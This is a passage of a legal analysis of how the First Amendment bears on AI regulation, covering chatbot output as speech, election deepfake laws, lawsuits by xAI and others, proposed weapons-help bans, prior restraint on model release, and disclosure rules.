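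Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons, according to Lawfare. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that no human speaker knows what a model's output will be as the model generates it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models have no intent to communicate.

These arguments are strongest against a developer's free-speech claim to a particular answer, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the model will say. OpenAI does not know what ChatGPT is about to tell the woman about her highway. The arguments are weaker when a developer has deliberately trained a model to avoid slurs or to present both sides of a dispute, because the developer has then knowingly made a choice about expression.

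Courts seem likely to apply the First Amendment to most rules about political answers, mainly to protect users as listeners. Those who argue that model output is not speech can cite the Supreme Court's statement that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". But if model output had no protection at all, a government could forbid chatbots to criticize the president while allowing praise, on the ground that no human wrote the criticism, and few judges would accept that.

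Some critics fear that companies would then use free-speech claims to escape privacy and consumer protection law. Volokh (2024) replies in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that the existing exceptions to free-speech protection, such as defamation, also apply to AI output.

### What courts have said about AI output

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, died by suicide. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company and its co-defendants asked the court to dismiss the case partly on First Amendment grounds, comparing chatbots to video games, which the Constitution protects.

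On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage" because the defendants had not explained why it should count as speech. But she also let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. The two rulings fit together awkwardly, since a right to receive speech does not help the company much if the output is not speech.

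TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the first statement contrary to "law and logic". But Conway left the question open, and one trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on chatbots. The nearest case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court said that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not change the mix just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. By analogy, a law requiring private chatbots to be politically neutral would probably be unconstitutional, because it would replace the developer's standards with the government's.

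The analogy may not hold. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted in a concurrence whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool. A chatbot trained to follow a detailed set of written principles resembles an edited feed more closely than does a chatbot whose political slant is an unintended result of its training data.

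*Moody* also made it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone has enforced it. In such a facial challenge, the court must work out everything the law covers, and the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

A pending Florida case may test how far free speech protects a developer when someone uses its model to plan violence. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

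### Strict scrutiny and its exceptions

If output counts as speech, the next question is what kind of rule the government has made. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, because it applies whatever the speaker says. A ban on using loudspeakers to discuss taxes is content-based, and if it covers only people who oppose taxes, it is also viewpoint-based, the kind of rule courts distrust most.

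Content-neutral rules get intermediate scrutiny, which they often survive. Content-based rules usually get strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve it, which normally means that no less restrictive method would work. According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, laws that regulate a chatbot's message get strict scrutiny and rarely survive it. A limit on how many requests a customer can send per minute would be content-neutral. Almost any list of forbidden answers would be content-based, because someone has to read an answer to tell whether it is forbidden.

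Governments have much more freedom to punish a few narrow categories of speech. The table gives the main ones that could matter for AI.

| Category | What the government or plaintiff has to show | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | The speaker meant to cause lawless action that was imminent and likely | An organizer sends AI-written messages urging an angry crowd to storm a counting center now |
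| True threats | A serious expression of intent to commit violence, by someone at least reckless about how it would come across | A man has a model write death threats and sends them to an election official |
| Defamation | A false factual claim that damages a reputation, with some fault by the speaker | A campaign publishes a fake recording of its opponent taking a bribe |
| Fraud | A deliberate falsehood that someone relied on and lost by | A caller uses a candidate's cloned voice to collect donations |
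| Speech integral to crime | The words help carry out a crime | A chemist sends a bomber instructions, knowing what they are for |

In every example, a person uses the words or the model to do something wrong. Most of the categories depend on that person's state of mind, but a developer releasing a general-purpose model usually has no particular listener or crime in mind. The exceptions therefore cover malicious users much better than they cover developers.

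Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist using ChatGPT got the false answer that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist did not believe it. In May 2025 a state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault.

### Why a lie is not enough

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor.

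Four of the six justices rejected the idea that false statements have no protection simply because they are false. They suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could check a claim. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied a more lenient test but agreed that the law covered too much. In 2013, Congress passed a narrower version that punishes people who lie about medals to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

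The case shows why a general ban on political falsehood is hard to write. If someone knowingly posts a false claim that voting machines switched a million votes, the lie has no identifiable victim. But if the post accuses a particular manufacturer of rigging its machines, the manufacturer can sue for defamation. Fox News paid Dominion Voting Systems about $787 million in 2023 to settle such a suit.

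### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

States have nevertheless tried to restrict election deepfakes. The leading challenger to these restrictions is Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies. In July 2024 he posted an AI-generated video, labeled as parody, in which Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. Elon Musk shared it without mentioning the label.

AB 2655, one of two laws California passed that September, required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). The state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online services, so the court did not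 rule on the free-speech claims. A federal version could avoid the conflict because Congress can amend Section 230.

The other law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed "materially deceptive" audio or video of candidates, election officials or voting equipment. Judge John Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, struck it down on August 29, 2025. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and mentioned fake robocalls in President Biden's voice that had told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary. The law failed for other reasons:

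- It covered only fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, so a fake that flattered a candidate was legal. That made it viewpoint-based.
- It did not fit the exceptions for defamation or fraud, since nobody had to have suffered any harm and almost anyone who received the content could sue.
- California had not shown that less restrictive methods, such as fact-checking and existing defamation law, would fail.
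- Whether a video is "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate depends on who watches it, so the law was too vague.

Parodies were legal only with a disclaimer in large type, which could fill the whole screen. Mendez thought this would "kill the joke".

The ruling protects only the plaintiffs, although anyone else facing the law could make the same arguments. In it, Mendez suggested that California could limit a new law to falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation, or to provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. He also suggested letting only candidates who had suffered harm sue.

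Minnesota's deepfake law has lasted longer, mostly for procedural reasons. It criminalizes sharing a realistic fake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer knows or should know it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also sued there, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post.

The Eighth Circuit declined on February 9, 2026 to temporarily block Minnesota's election deepfake law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), which quotes the decision. The court held that one plaintiff, Kohls, had no standing to sue because a video labeled as parody is not realistic enough to fall under the law. Another plaintiff, Franson, had standing but had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, which was too long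 for a preliminary injunction. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. In March the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

Musk's company X also challenged the law. In December 2025 a judge rejected its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). The ruling did not address X's First Amendment claim (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

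### False claims about who can vote

A case that doesn't involve AI may matter more for future rules. Within 60 days of an election, Minnesota forbids people to spread information they know to be materially false if they intend to stop someone from voting. This law is close to the narrow kind of rule that Mendez recommended. On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction that protects an activist group and its members from the law.

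Minnesota Voters Alliance wants to tell people that felons on supervised release cannot vote. A state statute allows them to, but the group believes the Minnesota constitution does not. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge David Stras (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment protects this speech whether or not it is correct. False statements about voting are not one of the historical exceptions to that protection. The law restricting such statements is not a fraud law either, because it applies even if nobody believes the claim and acts on it.

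The law then failed strict scrutiny. The state has contact details for every felon under supervision, so it could simply tell them they may vote. The law was also too narrow to be convincing, since the group could legally have advertised that 16-year-olds may vote, which would encourage illegal ballots. Because any injured person could sue, political opponents could also use the law to harass the group.

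The decision binds federal trial courts in seven states, but it is a preliminary ruling about a real legal dispute. A fake message that the polls close at ten when they close at eight involves no such dispute, because no constitutional provision supports the false time. The state also cannot contact the victims directly if it does not know who got the message. Stras left room for laws against misleading voters about procedures if those laws meet First Amendment standards. A legislature would have the best chance with a law that covered false claims in both directions and required proof that someone had lost a vote, though such a law could punish the sender only after the harm.

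Mendez and Stras disagreed somewhat about vagueness. Stras found words such as "impede" and "interfere" clear enough for an ordinary person, while Mendez objected to wording that depends on predictions about elections. Drafters would do better to base a rule on a described act than on its predicted political effect.

### Laws aimed at AI companies

The deepfake laws mainly punish people who share content, but a law Minnesota passed in May 2026 applies to the companies that provide the tools. It bans AI "nudification", which means generating fake nude or sexual images of real people. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

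Musk's AI company xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the definition of nudity is far too broad and could cover shirtless men or a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers (examples from Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), relying on *Moody*, replied in its brief that a few doubtful examples cannot defeat a law with many proper uses.

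On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide the First Amendment question and found only that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm. Minnesota may well have a better case here than California had with its election law, as MPR News (2026) suggested, because intimate images of a private person have little to do with political debate. The law might still cover too much, as the example of the sumo wrestlers shows.

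xAI's suit against Colorado, filed on April 9, 2026, raises a different issue. The state's 2024 AI law required developers and users of AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI argued that this forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The company objected both to losing speech that Colorado disliked and to having to produce speech that it preferred.

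The free-speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's opinions than for a hiring tool. Discrimination law has always restricted some words, and the Supreme Court has said that an employer can't escape it by calling a "White Applicants Only" sign free speech. A score that decides who gets an interview looks much more like the employer's conduct than a contribution to debate. But if a state used a discrimination law to control what a chatbot tells voters about affirmative action, *Moody* would support xAI's argument.

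The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department's complaint also called the law's disclosure requirements compelled speech, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

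No judge ruled on any of these claims. On April 27 the court approved an agreement between xAI and the state to suspend enforcement, and Colorado then replaced the law. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the new version drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave little to litigate. xAI and the department got much of what they wanted, but the case set no precedent.

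If a court accepts xAI's theory, the ruling will also limit the laws conservatives can pass. A federal law requiring every private chatbot to avoid "woke" ideas would build the government's preferred views into AI systems in the same way. President Trump's order against "woke" AI is easier to defend because it covers only AI that the government buys.

### Two rules put through the test

Suppose Congress is considering two rules for developers, each with fines for violations. One forbids them to offer a model that generates "harmful election misinformation". The other forbids them to offer a model that gives users specific, non-public help with making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that could kill more than 50 people. (A requirement of approval before release would raise the separate problem of prior restraint.)

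Both rules probably regulate speech, because they block answers that users want to read. A court that agreed with Salib would reject a free-speech challenge to either rule at this step. Both rules are content-based. The election rule might also be viewpoint-based, if officials treated false doubts about a result as harmful but ignored false reassurance.

The election rule does not fit any exception. It would cover some defamation and fraud, but also speech by the activists in Minnesota and by a novelist writing about a stolen election. The weapons rule comes closer to fitting the exception for speech integral to crime. Since 1999 federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. But the weapons rule would apply even to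 a developer without that intent or knowledge, so it would probably have to pass strict scrutiny as well.

A court would accept that the government has a compelling interest in both honest elections and preventing mass murder. The rules differ most in whether true information can remedy the harm and how much political debate they would restrict. An election office can answer a false claim by publishing the real results or the correct closing time, but a health department can't undo the release of a working nerve agent recipe by publishing more information. Blocking such a recipe would also restrict very little political debate, while the election rule would apply to arguments that voters have every few years.

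The election rule would probably fail here, and its vagueness would also be a problem. A developer could not tell in advance which claims officials would consider harmful, so its safest policy would be to have the model refuse most questions about elections. Congress could improve the rule by limiting it to false voting dates and places, but a model can give a wrong date without anyone intending to deceive voters.

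The weapons rule has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) strongly supports it. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful uses of international law such as petitioning the United Nations. The majority applied a demanding test but gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about national security. Under that precedent, Congress can presumably also ban instruction in making anthrax.

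### Where the weapons rule is vulnerable

*Holder* was about help given in coordination with known terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. The weapons rule would apply to every user. Most people who ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses are probably students, doctors or researchers. A vaccine scientist could argue that Congress should have required identity checks instead of blocking the answers for everyone. An exception for vetted laboratories would weaken that objection.

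The government would also need evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to children. The Court rejected the studies because they showed at most a correlation, and the effects were small. A developer could cite the 2025 laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it. The government could answer that newer models are far more capable and that it cannot wait for an attack to prove its case. Judges would probably give that answer more weight when the risk is a pandemic than when it is aggression from video games, but they might still want to see test results, some of which are secret.

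Limiting the rule to non-public help makes it narrower and so easier to defend, but creates a different weakness. If anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help, fining one company for it does little to prevent an attack. A court could then ask why Congress was restricting speech for so little benefit. The government would have to show that the rule also covers open-weight developers, or that the restricted model is substantially better.

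"Help" also needs a definition. Correcting a user's purification step is help, but explaining why a historical weapons program failed is also help in a sense. Congress could define help as an answer that materially increases a user's ability to complete a listed step, and exclude history, policy and general science.

Adding cyber weapons would make the rule much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of software flaws, and companies use them to repair their systems, so a ban on explaining flaws would suppress much useful speech. The government has an easier case when a model breaks into a computer by itself, because hacking is conduct and does not become protected speech just because the model wrote text along the way.

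## Free-speech limits on release approval and required disclosure

If Congress required developers to get approval before releasing a model, the rule might be a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, because the model would stay offline while the developer challenged the rule in court. If Congress instead fined developers for offering a dangerous model, a developer could still release its model and argue in court that the fine was unconstitutional. Courts accept prior restraints much less readily than later punishment, even for the same words.

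### Why courts distrust censorship in advance

A censor has to guess what effect an article will have, while a prosecutor has to persuade a jury about one that people have already read. Censors also have a reason to be too strict, because people will blame them for approving a harmful article but may never hear about a harmless one they blocked. Even a short delay can be as bad as a ban if, for example, it holds up a leaflet about a candidate until after the election.

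*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) arose after officials used a nuisance law to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused the police chief of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the state could not silence the paper in advance, though officials could still sue it for defamation. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

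In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government cited national security in trying to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three. All nine justices wrote separately, and the test lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

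The closest precedent on dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. The judge reasoned that publishing sufficiently destructive information could end everyone's lives, and with them their free speech. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case.

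The judge's reasoning applies well to a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because no later fine could repair the damage. But the ruling came from a trial court, no appeals court reviewed it, and it does not bind other judges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the government also had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb can do. They doubt that a court would accept a comparable ban on AI research without hard evidence of the danger.

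The case also shows that an order can do little once people can get the information elsewhere, perhaps from a foreign model they can download.

### Whether code and weights count as speech

These precedents matter only if releasing a model is a form of speech. Past rulings on this question concern ordinary software. Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, and a computer then converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs.

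In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although other courts still cite it.

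In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended First Amendment coverage to object code that one programmer shares with another. But it still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock them.

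A more recent ruling is less favorable to software publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, offers files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's license. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Courts must consider how people use the code, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything. The company lost because its complaint did not explain these things, so the court did not reach the question of prior restraint.

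In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in which it upheld New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code. If the Court takes the case, its decision could also determine how judges treat model weights.

Weights look more like object code than source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, because even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and understand what they mean. Mark and Scher agree about weights, but they expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write, read and discuss. They also think classifying AI research papers would be a prior restraint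 of the most suspect kind.

Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) takes the milder position that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the amendment.

Under Krause's approach, the same file could count as speech in one setting but not in another. If a researcher sends colleagues the weights of a small model so they can check a claim about how it stores facts, the weights are part of a scientific exchange. If a company posts the same weights so businesses can run a customer-service chatbot, they work more like a machine part. A law that applied only to the most powerful models would not affect most scientific exchange of this kind, which should make the law easier to defend.

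Even if weights are not speech, restricting them can restrict speech. Ink and paper are not speech, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the large quantities of them that newspapers used. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unprotected, and that limits on weights might likewise violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model.

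Most people use chatbots online and never need the weights, so a limit on publishing weights is easier to defend than a limit on offering the chatbot. A limit on weights also fits the risks fairly well, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Regulating a tool or licensing speech

The government's best argument is that it would be controlling what a model does, not what it says. The usual test for such rules comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. A rule that restricts speech only as a side effect can stand if it meets four conditions:

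- The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
- The rule serves an important interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

A review of hacking ability fits this test well. If officials delay a model because it can break into hospital networks, their reason does not depend on the views its output expresses about taxes. They would still have to show that a narrower measure, such as delaying only the hacking functions, would not be enough.

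The D.C. Circuit has twice accepted a similar argument about software. Federal law bans tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. In 2022, the court ruled that the government may regulate code for its function, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does*. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), it rejected the challengers' claim that the exemption process was a system for licensing speech, because the process had no close connection to expression, according to IP Update's *Digital Rights, Digital Wrongs*. The same court would hear appeals over emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but a chatbot has a much closer connection to expression than a tool for unlocking DVDs.

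*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government because it involved a platform that people use to speak. Congress had required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern that China could collect users' data was unrelated to content.

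The government had also argued that China might secretly change what users saw, but the Court did not rely on that argument. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch said the Court was right not to endorse it. The decision therefore gives more support to a law about hacking than to one about covert slant. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which let Congress ban training for terrorist groups, shows a limit of the argument about function. The government said the lenient *O'Brien* test should apply because it was regulating conduct. The Court disagreed because the ban depended on what the speakers said. They could not teach the groups a specific skill, but could share general knowledge. The Court still upheld the ban under a more demanding test. Mark and Scher find the ruling encouraging for AI regulation because the Court did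 not require proof that an attack was imminent.

If an examiner reads a model's answers to see whether they would help someone make a nerve agent, the review depends on content in the same way. *O'Brien* is a better fit for rules about a model that hacks a network by itself. One law could cover both dangers, but a court might apply a different test to each.

The argument that release approval amounts to licensing speech is based on the power it gives officials. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. Although the ordinance regulated the racks and not what the newspapers printed, the Supreme Court struck down this part of it because the mayor could have favored friendly newspapers without giving an honest reason. An official with similar freedom over release dates could delay a chatbot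 because it criticized the president and cite a security concern instead.

Delaying approval of a general-purpose model also blocks far more speech than the dangerous uses alone. If officials hold up a model for 30 days because of its hacking skills, people also cannot use it to draft speeches or look up a candidate's record. Older models can still do those jobs, so the loss is modest while the delay is short. The delay would be harder to justify if officials could extend it indefinitely.

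### The safeguards in *Freedman* and the exception in *Thomas*

The Supreme Court does not forbid every system of approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater manager had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but the Court still reversed the manager's conviction because the process was unfair. It required three safeguards:

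- The censor must go to court and prove that the law allows the ban.
- Until a judge rules, the censor may hold up the film only briefly, for a fixed time and to keep things as they are.
- The court must reach a final decision quickly.

Later cases suggest what "briefly" means. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before a case reached a judge. In 1971 it let customs officers seize imported material they considered obscene, but only if the government went to court within 14 days and the court decided within 60 more.

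These rules apply to officials who judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana in a public park, where events of more than 50 people required a permit. The Court held unanimously that *Freedman* does not apply to a content-neutral permit, because the park officials were managing crowds regardless of what anyone said. Such a permit still needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions. Chicago's rules met this test because they listed the reasons for refusing a permit, required a written explanation and gave officials at most 28 days to decide.

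Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive if Congress included safeguards like these. That seems right in principle, but neither the current review nor the FRONTIER Act's emergency order includes all of them.

### Applying the safeguards to a 30-day review

The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so it does not formally restrain a developer that submits a model. But a request can become a restraint if officials back it with threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this advice as censorship. A developer could make a similar argument about a delay officials requested, but it would have to show that they had threatened it and were trying to suppress speech. The export controls on Anthropic might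 help show a threat, but they would not show an intent to suppress speech.

The White House has cited free speech to explain why the review is limited. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, it said in a social media post in June 2026, on the day President Trump signed the order, that it was not overseeing all new models because this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) attributes the post to the White House science office. A chilling effect is when people avoid lawful speech because they fear getting into trouble.

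The statement does not bind courts, and officials could still argue that reviewing a few models with dangerous cyber abilities is constitutional. But if Congress later required approval for every new model, any company that sued would probably quote the statement.

If Congress instead made the 30-day review mandatory for models that are unusually good at hacking, a court that considered the rule content-neutral would apply *Thomas*. Thirty days is close to Chicago's 28-day limit, but the secret threshold would be a problem because neither the developer nor the public could tell whether officials were applying the same standard to everyone. The government could publish the general standard and show a judge the classified tests in private.

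The partners' stage that follows would be harder to defend. If a mandatory law let officials control that stage without a deadline, the law would lack the time limit that made Chicago's permit acceptable.

If the review also covered answers about chemical weapons, a court might consider it content-based and apply *Freedman*. The government would then have to go to court to block the model after the 30 days. OpenAI's proposal, which lets a developer release its model once the evaluators' deadline passes, avoids this problem because the evaluators could not block anything.

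### Applying them to a 45-day emergency order

The FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days, has more legal force.

| | *Freedman* | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to go to court | The government | The developer |
| Time before a judge can review the evidence | Brief and fixed | Usually until a final order, which could be day 40 or later |
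| Deadline for the court's decision | Prompt | None, although the court must set a schedule within 10 days |
| What happens in the meantime | The restraint may only keep things as they are | The Secretary can take a model off the market |

The order would probably fail under the *Freedman* rules because the developer has to start the court case, even though the Secretary has to justify the order at the department's own hearing. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have excused the city from going to court, partly because an owner with a whole business at stake has good reason to sue. The same is true of a frontier developer. But even those justices wanted a judge to be able to review the decision promptly.

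A judge might never review the evidence for a provisional order that lapsed on day 45. This could be a problem even under *Thomas*, which still requires effective review.

The test a court applied would probably depend on the danger. If a model were breaking into computers without human control, a suspension would resemble shutting down a faulty machine, and a court might apply *O'Brien* or *Thomas*. If the Secretary acted because the model explained how to make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the suspension was a ban on information and had to meet Justice Stewart's standard. The bill requires a "present or impending" risk but sets no minimum probability, so it requires much less than Stewart's proof that damage will "surely" follow.

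Judges would still be reluctant to put a model back online if the government had strong evidence of an approaching attack. The judge in *The Progressive* temporarily blocked the article, then held a fuller hearing within weeks. Congress could similarly let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require the government to file in court within, say, seven days.

### When the government can require disclosure

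Publication rules avoid prior restraint if a company can release its model without waiting for approval of its report. But the First Amendment also protects people from being forced to speak, so it limits these rules too.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require such ads to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unduly burdensome.

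The *Zauderer* test applies only to commercial speech, such as advertising, and judges disagree about how far that category extends. If a disclosure rule about commercial speech does not qualify for *Zauderer*, a court may use the stricter *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case about a utility's advertising. The government must then show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, the court will usually apply strict scrutiny.

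*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the word "uncontroversial" more important. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how lower courts have extended this idea. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested the state could require companies to publish their existing policies. But this law made companies discuss politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen, so the court applied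 strict scrutiny.

The same court blocked a requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. It upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation, but courts have struck down some cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest, based on these cases, that courts are more likely to uphold requirements that companies state facts about how a product works than requirements that they give opinions about its dangers.

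### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 is an early test of disclosure requirements for AI companies. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI available in the state to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The summary does not have to list every work.

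xAI sued in federal court in the Central District of California in late 2025, making claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that the law was really meant to expose bias in training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Bernal found nothing in its text that required companies to discuss bias, and thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models.

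But Bernal did not apply *Zauderer*, even though the disclosures seemed factual, because the Supreme Court has used that test mainly for misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal found it too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. Bernal also warned of a "distinct possibility" that xAI would later win its First Amendment claim.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California therefore can still enforce the law against xAI. The free-speech group behind Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports the state. It argues that governments should have substantial freedom to require accurate and useful information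 about commercial products.

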